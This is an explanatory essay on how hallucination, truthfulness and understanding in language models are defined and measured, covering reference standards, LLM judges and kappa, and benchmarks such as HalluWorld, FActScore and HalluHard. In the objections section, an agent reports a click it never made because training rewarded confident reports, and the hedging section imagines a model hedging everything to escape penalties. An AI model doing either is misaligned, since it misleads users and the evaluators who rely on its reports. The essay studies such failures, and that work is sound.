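# How truthfulness, understanding and hallucination are defined and measured in language models

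## What an operational definition is and how language models are tested

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Researchers who study the quality of the replies use everyday words to describe them, saying that a model hallucinates, tells the truth, or knows or understands something. Different groups use different procedures to decide whether one of these words applies, and the procedures can give different results for the same reply.

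*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might well call this a hallucination, because summaries are judged against the supplied text and the reply contradicts it. A researcher who works on question answering might not, because the reply is true and answers in that field are judged against facts about the world. OpenAI's public explainer *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, so the reply is not a hallucination under that definition either.

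The two researchers disagree because they check the answer against different things, or reference standards, not because either has misread anything. Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases with a single definition, which treats hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a stated reference world. They also point to a practical problem with having no shared definition. If a developer announces that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", the figure means little unless readers know how the hallucinations were counted.

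### Operational definitions and construct validity

An operational definition states which procedure decides whether a term applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman introduced the idea in 1927. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory reached pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, which gave him reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. His main example was length. We can measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler and the distance to the moon by the travel time of light, but neither method works for distant stars. Bridgman thought that, strictly, two different procedures define two different concepts, which may share a name for convenience if their results agree wherever both procedures work. The Holmes case fails this condition because both researchers' procedures work on the reply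 but give opposite verdicts.

Psychologists adopted the idea enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. In 1923, before Bridgman's book appeared, Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* had already defined measurable intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. Boring considered this a narrow starting point and wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence". US Army testing had put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, and the public was alarmed at the idea of a nation of fourteen-year-olds. But the number measured only performance on the tests, and some competent army surgeons had scored low on them.

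If intelligence is defined strictly as whatever the test measures, nobody can ask whether the test measures intelligence well, because it does so by definition. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that a separate concept for every procedure would break science into unmanageable pieces. Later psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools, which they could revise when a procedure fitted badly with the rest of what people meant by the word.

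Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea for qualities that have no agreed measure. In their main example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, so the investigator collects more evidence. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results favor the anxiety interpretation over the ambition one, though no single correlation is decisive.

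People can come to trust a test more than the standard they first used to check it. Psychologists first trusted Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements. By 1955, as Cronbach and Meehl observe, a psychologist would believe a child's score of 135 even if three teachers called the child stupid.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. If several mathematics tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should also separate mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity).

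### How a model produces an answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal settings to assign a higher probability to whatever comes next. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, received the name DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, and when asked how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Pretraining raises the probability of text like the text the model has seen, whether true or false, so the model can assign a high probability to a popular misconception.

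In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks that a program can score. This turns a text predictor into a model that answers requests, and developers often also aim to reduce confident falsehoods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A finding about a pretrained model may therefore not hold for the product people talk to.

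The same prompt can produce different answers because of sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. If the model gives March a probability of 0.3 and June 0.2 after the words "born in", about three runs in ten will produce March and two will produce June. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A developer can instead have the program always take the most likely token, which removes most of the variation but also hides how much probability the model gave to other tokens. The operational definition therefore includes whether a test scores one answer, the most common of twenty or the average,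 and this choice can change the result.

A model's probabilities can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely they match how often its answers are right. The usual comparison, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is with a weather forecaster. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other percentages. For a language model, researchers gather the answers to which it gave a 70% probability and count how many were correct. (Statistical theories of hallucination use a weaker, formal version of the idea.) Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who announces 30% every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. OpenAI's 2023 charts for its model GPT-4, which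 Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, though post-training can make a model less calibrated.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from those numbers. To build a probe for truth, researchers might give the model a few thousand statements already sorted into true and false, record the activations that each statement produces, train the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and then test it on statements that were not in its training set. If it does well on those, the activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones, at least for statements of that kind. Researchers need a different experiment to find out whether the model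 uses this information when it writes an answer. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which activations helped to predict whether a model's answers were accurate.

### Benchmarks, judges and agreement

Most testing uses benchmarks, which score only a model's outputs. A question-answering benchmark consists of a list of questions, a reference answer for each, and a rule for comparing the model's reply with that answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes any benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between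 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined the phenomenon being measured, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

Exact matching, which 81% of these benchmarks used at least in part, suits multiple-choice questions and numbers but works badly on free text. If the reference answer is "221B Baker Street", the reply "he has rooms at 221b, Baker St." scores zero. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model, called a judge, which receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and labels the reply correct or incorrect. Judges also make mistakes, so careful evaluators have people label a sample of the same replies and check how often the judge agrees with them.

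Raw agreement can flatter a judge. Suppose a judge and a person each label 100 answers, each marks 90 correct and 10 incorrect, and they give the same label to 90 of the answers. That sounds good. But two graders who handed out labels at random in those proportions would already agree on about 82 answers: 81 that both happened to mark correct and 1 that both marked incorrect. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

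κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Had both graders split their labels evenly between correct and incorrect, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% would have given a kappa of 0.80. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A popular verbal scale calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but the statisticians who proposed the bands, Landis and Koch, gave no evidence for them.

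In practice, judges tend to grade somewhat less reliably than people. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, compared a judge with two human reviewers on 200 grading decisions. The reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time, a kappa of 0.82. The judge agreed with one of them 89.5% of the time and with the other 87%, for kappas of 0.69 and 0.64, and most of its errors were lenient. A judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests legal questions about statutes, was more often too strict. In 10.8% of all cases it rejected an answer that people had accepted, and in only 0.9% of all cases it accepted one that people had rejected. These figures give a kappa of about 0.74, higher than in the Brazilian test, but the judge marked 62% of the tested model's answers correct while people marked 72% correct. A judge with a fairly high kappa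 can therefore still change a model's score by ten percentage points, and an evaluator has to check the judge's grades to know in which direction.

Correlation is even weaker evidence. If a judge gave every answer half the marks that people gave it, its scores would correlate perfectly with theirs but almost never match them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first step, then compares each judge's kappa with the 0.801 that the study's human annotators reached among themselves.

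People disagree too, especially on questions that require more judgment than whether an exam answer is right. In Bean and colleagues' review, 46 papers were each read by two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.52 on a statistic closely related to kappa. The review's percentages are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest.

### Truth, belief and grasp

Words like "hallucinate" and "understand" mix three questions that require different evidence. One is whether the answer is true. An evaluator can judge this by comparing the answer with a reference standard, without looking inside the model. The Holmes reply, for example, is true of the world regardless of what produced it.

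Another question is whether the model believes its answer, meaning loosely that the answer matches something the model holds steadily. The evidence for this has to come from the model, through the probabilities it assigns, how much its answers vary between draws, or a probe. A lucky guess is true even though the model doesn't believe it, and the model may believe a misconception it absorbed from its training text. The three birthdays are all false, and the model can hardly have believed all three. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so the birthdays qualify. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word for mistaken beliefs, and they classify separately the cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but has been trained to sound confident. Under their definition, we would need to know more about the model to classify the birthday errors.

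The remaining question is whether the model understands what it is saying. A model might reply every time, and with high probability, that Holmes is fictional, and then explain how to send him a letter. An evaluator has to test whether the model can use the idea in situations that the original question did not cover, and here construct validity becomes hard to establish. In Bean and colleagues' review, 38% of the benchmarks used material from existing sources such as human exams. An examiner seldom asks students the same question in five different phrasings, because a student who can answer one can usually answer the others. Bean and colleagues warn that small changes of wording are known to change a language model's answer.

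## Choosing the standard that answers are checked against

The two verdicts on the Sherlock Holmes reply came from checking it against two different standards, the supplied passage and the facts about the world. Researchers also use other standards. They have changed the standard several times as language models took on new kinds of work, but have kept using the word "hallucination".

### From mistranslations to mistaken actions

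Liu and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" back to machine translation. Lee and colleagues (2019) used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. They made small changes to source sentences and looked for cases where the translation no longer related to the source, so the source sentence was the only standard they needed.

Maynez and colleagues (2020) extended the word "hallucination" to any part of a summary that the original document doesn't support, even if it is true. It became standard in this line of work to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.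 A summary claiming that the agency rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination. If another summary added that the vaccine needs deep-freeze storage, which the article never mentions, that would be an extrinsic hallucination, even though it is true.

Summarisation researchers were measuring faithfulness, which is whether a given source supports the text. Factual correctness is whether the text agrees with facts about the world. The storage remark is correct but unfaithful, while a summary that accurately repeats an article's errors is faithful but incorrect. Which standard matters depends on the task. For example, a lawyer needs a summary of a witness statement to keep the witness's mistakes.

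The same standard can also be applied to pictures. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,000 replies about photographs, some written by models and some by people imitating a model's mistakes. Annotators marked any factual claim that couldn't be verified from the picture, so a caption that correctly gave the height of a tower would count as a hallucination. Hedged wording such as "it looks like" didn't count. But the paper first describes hallucinations as plausible outputs that are factually incorrect, which is a different standard.

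Source-based definitions became hard to apply when people began asking models questions without supplying any text. A widely cited 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, for example, defined hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. Later authors broadened "source" to include reference works and general knowledge. The survey by Huang and colleagues divides hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which contradict or invent facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the model's own logic. The term now covered false answers given without any source, as well as true answers that depart from a supplied text.

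An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, for example by clicking through a website. MIRAGE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, counts an agent's action as a hallucination if it doesn't fit the agent's instructions, its earlier steps or what it can currently observe. An agent that clicks a button is acting as if the button exists, and an evaluator can check whether it does, even though the click itself is neither true nor false.

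### Definitions relative to the training data

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), three of whom also co-wrote the 2023 survey, object to this widening. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input, and use "factuality" for agreement with the world.

Bang and colleagues use the Summer Olympics as an example. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and after the 2024 Paris Games someone asks it which Summer Games were the latest. If it answers Tokyo in 2021, it is out of date but consistent with its training data, so the answer counts as a factual error but not a hallucination. If it answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, it hallucinates. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris"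 is a hallucination, even though it is true.

A popular misconception that the model absorbed in training isn't a hallucination under this definition either. Bang and colleagues therefore classify TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, as a test of factuality rather than hallucination. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which would include those answers. Hallucinations and factual errors are worth separating because they have different remedies. Declining to answer when uncertain avoids hallucinations but doesn't add to a model's knowledge, whereas access to a search engine can correct an outdated fact.

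The new definitions also changed what the older labels mean, so a reader has to check which definition a paper uses. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data, and their "intrinsic" now includes content that the input merely fails to support. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) follows this usage and tests for intrinsic hallucination with SQuAD-v2, a reading-comprehension set in which half the questions have no answer in the passage. A model that makes up an answer to one of them adds something the passage doesn't contain, which summarisation researchers would often have called extrinsic. Cossio describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality", which merges the standards that Bang and colleagues want to separate.

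Checking an answer against a model's training data is hard, because most developers of commercial models don't publish it. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that nearly all advanced models have trained on it. In one task, a language model writes 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation, so that developers can't train on them in advance. The hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions that a model gets wrong. GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, declined 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong.

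Another task uses questions about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and measures how often the model treats them as real. GPT-4o did so in 42% of cases, Llama 3.1 405B in 7% and the small model Mistral 7B in 86%. For hallucination against supplied text, Bang and colleagues rely on existing benchmarks. One of these compares summaries with the original news articles, and in December 2024 GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5% of its summaries. GPT-4o's hallucination rate could therefore be quoted as 1.5%, 42% or 45%, depending on the task, though the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in standard.

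*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defends the use of Wikipedia as a documented approximation, which is better than an unstated assumption. That seems fair, but the approximation blurs the distinction that Bang and colleagues set out to draw. If Wikipedia gives one date for a battle and a thousand other web pages give another, a model that repeats the second date is consistent with its training data, but the benchmark marks it wrong. In practice the question task measures agreement with Wikipedia, and a factuality test built from Wikipedia would grade most answers the same way. The bookshop task fits the definition better, since a shop that never existed presumably doesn't appear in anyone's training data.

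*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) applies the training-data standard most strictly. It defines a hallucination as any claim that the training data don't support, explicitly including correct claims, although an early footnote describes hallucination as false information. The paper studies differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the finished model. The researchers trained GPT-J, an older model with public pretraining data, on about 20,000 more Wikipedia articles, with and without the noise, and had it write articles on some of the same topics.

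Graduate students then judged each claim in a sample of the results twice, once for whether it was correct and once for whether the original article supported it. The sample covered only 30 articles, but the two standards gave noticeably different results:

| Articles sampled | Standard | Without privacy noise | With privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automatic score | Correctness | 0.51 | 0.43 |
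| Higher automatic score | Support | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Lower automatic score | Correctness | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Lower automatic score | Support | 0.19 | 0.09 |

For the lower-scoring articles, the noise barely lowered the score when answers were checked for truth, but halved it when they were checked for support. The support scores are probably too low under the definition that Ramesh and colleagues adopted, because the students looked for support in one article, while the definition accepts it from anywhere in the training data.

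### One definition with the standard left open

Liu and colleagues don't try to pick a winner among these standards. They let the evaluator choose, on condition that the choice is explicit. Their definition has four components:

- The reference world, W, settles what is true for the task. Formally W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and R the rules for which states and histories can occur together. A document, a database or a game simulator can all serve as W.
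- The view, V, selects the part of W that is relevant to a given input x and that the model should have access to.
- The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when two disagree.
- The truth function, T, takes the input x and an atomic claim c, meaning a single statement that an evaluator can judge by itself, and returns true, false or unknown.

If y is the model's output and C(y) is the set of claims in it that a user can observe, the rule is:

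y hallucinates if and only if C(y) contains at least one claim c for which T(x, c) = false

One of their examples is a news article about a fictional company, TechCorp. It had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and its chief executive blamed supply problems. A model's summary states that TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. Here W is the set of facts in the article, V is the whole article, and P gives the article priority over any outside knowledge. T returns true for the revenue figure and false for both the exceeded expectations and the praise, so the summary contains hallucinations. This would be so even if TechCorp later found an accounting error and had in fact beaten expectations, because the article would still take priority under P.

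In another example, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the page's only two buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a Submit button and announces that it is completing the payment. W is the structure of the page, with a rule in R that the page contains exactly the elements listed in its code. V is the text of that code, and P ranks the page above the user's instruction. The agent's action implies that a Submit button exists, so T returns false and the agent has hallucinated. If the agent had read the page correctly but clicked "Cancel" because it planned poorly, Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error.

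The value "unknown" affects which claims count as hallucinations. For example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the model receives an encyclopedia entry explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country in a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. The claim about the capital is false and counts as a hallucination, but the claim about the population doesn't, because its value is "unknown".

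But an extrinsic hallucination, in the older sense, is something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. T would normally return unknown for it, and only false claims are caught, so the remark about storing the Ebola vaccine would pass. To catch it, an evaluator has to add a rule that the source is complete, so that anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues have such a rule for the web page, and they describe the earnings article as complete too, but their general definition doesn't require one. Their claim to cover the earlier definitions depends on having this rule, and two evaluators who used the same article but differed on the rule could report quite different hallucination rates.

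### The HalluWorld benchmark

The first version of the definition, from December 2025, came with plans for a family of benchmarks in artificial worlds, which Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built in *HalluWorld*. A simulator holds the complete state of its world, so a program can compute the right answer to a question without human labelling. The researchers can also change what the model sees without changing the world.

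The benchmark has three settings. Its hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. In the table, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had time to reason before answering. GPT-4o is an older model without that option.

| Setting | Reference world | What the model sees | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms on a grid | Objects, doors, and rules for fire, water and switches | A list of objects, a map drawn in characters, or both | 839 | 5.0% | 6.4% | 12.6% |
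| Chess | The position, past moves and rules of chess | A board diagram or a list of moves | 350 | 0.3% | 24.7% | 62.9% |
| Computer terminal | Files and running programs | A long record of commands and their output | 529 | 5.9% | 15.7% | 38.4% |

Within these totals, error rates varied widely by kind of question. In the grid rooms, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about things directly in view and on 25.3% of questions about causes and consequences, such as which tiles a flood will leave passable. Extra reasoning didn't help with questions about causes and consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 19.7% of them without it and 24.0% with it. Reasoning did help in chess, where GPT-5.5 was wrong on 48.3% of questions when it answered immediately and on 0.3% when it could reason first.

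Some of the grid rooms contain notice boards and signposts, a few of which give false information. When a sign contradicts what the model observes, the model should rely on its own observations. Even strong models partly deferred to such signs. More surprisingly, an accurate notice could increase errors. In one puzzle about a chain of switches, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time with a correct notice and 28.4% without it.

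In the terminal setting, the hardest questions were those whose correct answer was "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of them wrong, and no more than 2.8% in any other category. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, got 73.1% wrong. The terminal results need some caution because a language model wrote the questions and reference answers from the recorded sessions, and also rated whether each question had a clear answer. In chess, the labels come straight from a simulator. The reasoning models were also allowed far more text than the others, which Liu and colleagues warn exaggerates the gap between the two groups.

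The benchmark's scoring is looser than the definition. Liu and colleagues insist in their definition that not every wrong answer is a hallucination, but the benchmark counts every wrong answer as one. Examples include counting 15 blue balls where there are 14 and losing track of captures in an 80-move chess game. These errors may reflect a faulty picture of the world, but the score doesn't distinguish that from bad arithmetic. The "cannot determine" questions also depart from the formal rule, which requires a false claim. Any definite answer to them counts as a hallucination, even a lucky guess that is true of the simulated world.

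### Objections and replies

Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate internal modelling of the world, in a form that users can observe. Yet their formula takes only an output, a reference world and a policy, with no term for anything internal. Suppose two agents each report having clicked "Submit" on a page that has no such button. One misread the page. The other represented it correctly but reported success because its training had rewarded confident reports. The formula classifies both reports the same way, but in their commentary Liu and colleagues attribute the second to "incentive or reward errors", which they don't want to call hallucination. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays raise the same difficulty, since the formula immediately counts them as hallucinations.

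Liu and colleagues accept part of this, granting that a model with an excellent internal picture can still hallucinate by making overconfident statements, and that a model with a poor one can avoid it by abstaining. This is hard to reconcile with reserving the word "hallucination" for mistaken beliefs. In the benchmark paper, they say that their questions measure only stated beliefs and suggest examining internal activity in future work. For now, they have an operational definition of false output. The link to a faulty internal picture is a hypothesis about the cause and needs separate evidence.

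They give a firmer answer to researchers who regard hallucination mainly as a failure to express uncertainty. Suppose the page has a Submit button but the agent's internal picture omits it. A well-calibrated agent would admit that it doesn't know how to proceed. It would make no false claim, but the payment still wouldn't go through. This is a good argument that calibration isn't enough for a useful agent, but a weaker one about hallucination, since by their own rule the cautious agent hasn't hallucinated.

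Under this rule, long answers are also more likely to count as containing a hallucination, because one false claim is enough. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing a hallucination, and one with 100 claims has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100), although the model is equally reliable on each claim. Liu and colleagues treat the extraction of claims as a design choice that evaluators must make explicit. This doesn't directly solve the problem, but the benchmark largely avoids it by asking for short answers to narrow questions. An evaluator can report the share of false claims instead, but that share depends on how the answer is split into claims.

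Open questions pose a different problem because no reference world covers everything a person might ask. Liu and colleagues reply that evaluators should use a limited one with a fixed date, such as a Wikipedia snapshot or a set of clinical guidelines, and claim only to measure consistency with it. This works well where the records are complete. The official list of Nobel laureates gives Jon Fosse as the only winner of the 2023 literature prize, so a model that names Haruki Murakami makes a false claim. It works less well for Storyhouse. A Wikipedia snapshot omits most real bookshops too, so an evaluator can't treat a missing entry as proof that a claim is false, and T returns unknown for every detail the model invents about the shop. Such invention is a large part of what people mean by hallucination, and the rule may miss it outside well-documented areas.

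Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of conflict policy can also be subjective, but they argue that evaluators already make this choice, usually without stating it. The choice of the reference world, W, matters just as much. A model can become more faithful in its summaries while getting worse at facts about the world, because the two tests use different reference worlds.

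## Splitting answers into claims and labelling them

After choosing a reference standard, an evaluator still has to turn a free-text answer into a number. Usually, a person or a language model splits the answer into atomic claims, looks for evidence about each claim, labels the claim, and combines the labels into a score. Two evaluators using the same answer and standard can get very different results because they can make different choices at every step.

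### Scoring a biography

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. Sentences were too coarse a unit to check, because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 pieces of information on average and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912, and was perhaps the most admired scientist of her day." An annotator might split and label this as follows:

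| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Curie was a physicist | Supported |
| Curie was a chemist | Supported |
| She was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| She was born in 1867 | Supported |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics | Supported |
| She won it in 1903 | Supported |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Supported |
| She won it in 1912 | Not supported (it was 1911) |
| She was the most admired scientist of her day | Not supported (an opinion) |

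For an answer y, with A(y) as its list of claims and C as the knowledge source, the factual precision is

f(y) = (number of claims in A(y) that C supports) / (number of claims in A(y))

which here gives 7/9, or 78%. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals drop out. Another annotator might treat "born in Warsaw in 1867" as one claim and each prize with its year as one claim. That makes six claims, of which four are supported, and the score falls to 67%. If the annotator labels whole sentences, it is 50%.

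Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, every claim counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, though equal weighting means that a wrong year lowers the score as much as an invented Nobel Prize. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a successor to *FActScore* built on open models, keeps the same assumptions.

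The formula also does not measure what an answer leaves out. One of the paper's examples is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she regained her place in the succession. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of prompts answered alongside the score.

Freelance annotators labelled biographies of 183 people, generated by three systems that are now long out of date. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which combines a language model with a search engine, 71.5%. Annotators could also mark a claim as irrelevant, and they often did so for Perplexity because it copied search results that had little to do with the person. Irrelevant claims were still counted in the total, and without them Perplexity would have scored about 85%.

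The label "not supported" also covered very different cases. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found only 13 that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted. Another seven were labelled unsupported mostly because Wikipedia didn't mention something it probably would have mentioned if true, such as an actor's donations to charity. Five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes.

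### Automatic labels

Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. One language model splits the biography into claims, a retrieval program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a second model labels each claim true or false. For each system, the best variant gave a score within two percentage points of the one from human labelling.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A program that labelled claims at random would give every system about 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score for InstructGPT and 8.3 from the one for ChatGPT. Conversely, when ChatGPT was the judge, it labelled individual claims more accurately than a smaller model did, but its averages for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were further off because most of its mistakes were in accepting unsupported claims.

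SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model extracts claims that make sense by themselves. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the snippets Google returns, and uses what it has found to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. This works well for facts that encyclopedias state plainly. But a snippet is only a few lines of a page, so SAFE can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

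### Hedged, vague and unverifiable claims

Splitting an answer into claims can lose some of what it conveys, such as uncertainty. If the model had written that Curie "probably" won the chemistry prize in 1912 and the extractor dropped "probably", this cautious error would count as much as a confident one. Keeping the word would produce a claim about likelihood, which can't be checked against Wikipedia. Mickus and colleagues exempted hedged wording in their study of photographs, but a model could avoid penalties under that rule by hedging everything.

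Vague claims are easier to get right, and the formula does not reward the model for being specific. If the biography had put the chemistry prize "in the 1910s", Wikipedia would support the claim and the score would rise from 78% to 89%, although the reader would learn less.

When nobody can verify a claim, the evaluator has to decide whether to count it in the denominator. Dropping the opinion about Curie's reputation raises the score from 78% to 88%. That seems reasonable for an opinion, and Min and colleagues say that their method doesn't suit debatable statements. Dropping every unverifiable claim is riskier, because it would also remove invented details about obscure subjects such as the Storyhouse bookshop.

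### Checking the citations

Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by instructing models to cite a source for every factual claim. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, another language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user.

The judge then checks up to five claims from each answer. It searches the web in up to five rounds, opens full pages and PDF files instead of relying on snippets, and decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination even though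 the reference is valid.

In the three fields with citations, the hallucination rate is the share of extracted, verifiable claims that fail either check. In programming, where answers rarely cite anything, it is the share of whole responses that contain an invented package, import or function call. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each cited field. These are the rates for two of the strongest models at the time, with and without web search:

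| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average combines shares of claims with shares of responses, so it has no simple meaning, and the separate checks are more informative. On research questions, search cut the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Unsupported content fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude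 cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so some of Claude's lead may come from choosing sources that are easier to open.

A claim fails if the model states a true fact from its training text but cites the wrong paper for it, so a rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false. Fan and colleagues intend this, since they follow Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination and treat a correct citation as evidence that the model is drawing on a real document. But it makes the rates hard to compare with others. Models in the GPT-5 family have hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact, the question set that came with SAFE and covers well-documented topics, while GPT-5 averaged 71.8% on HalluHard.

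In the fields with citations, models tended to do worse later in the conversation, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. In programming, the error rate fell as the conversation went on because the follow-up questions became narrower.

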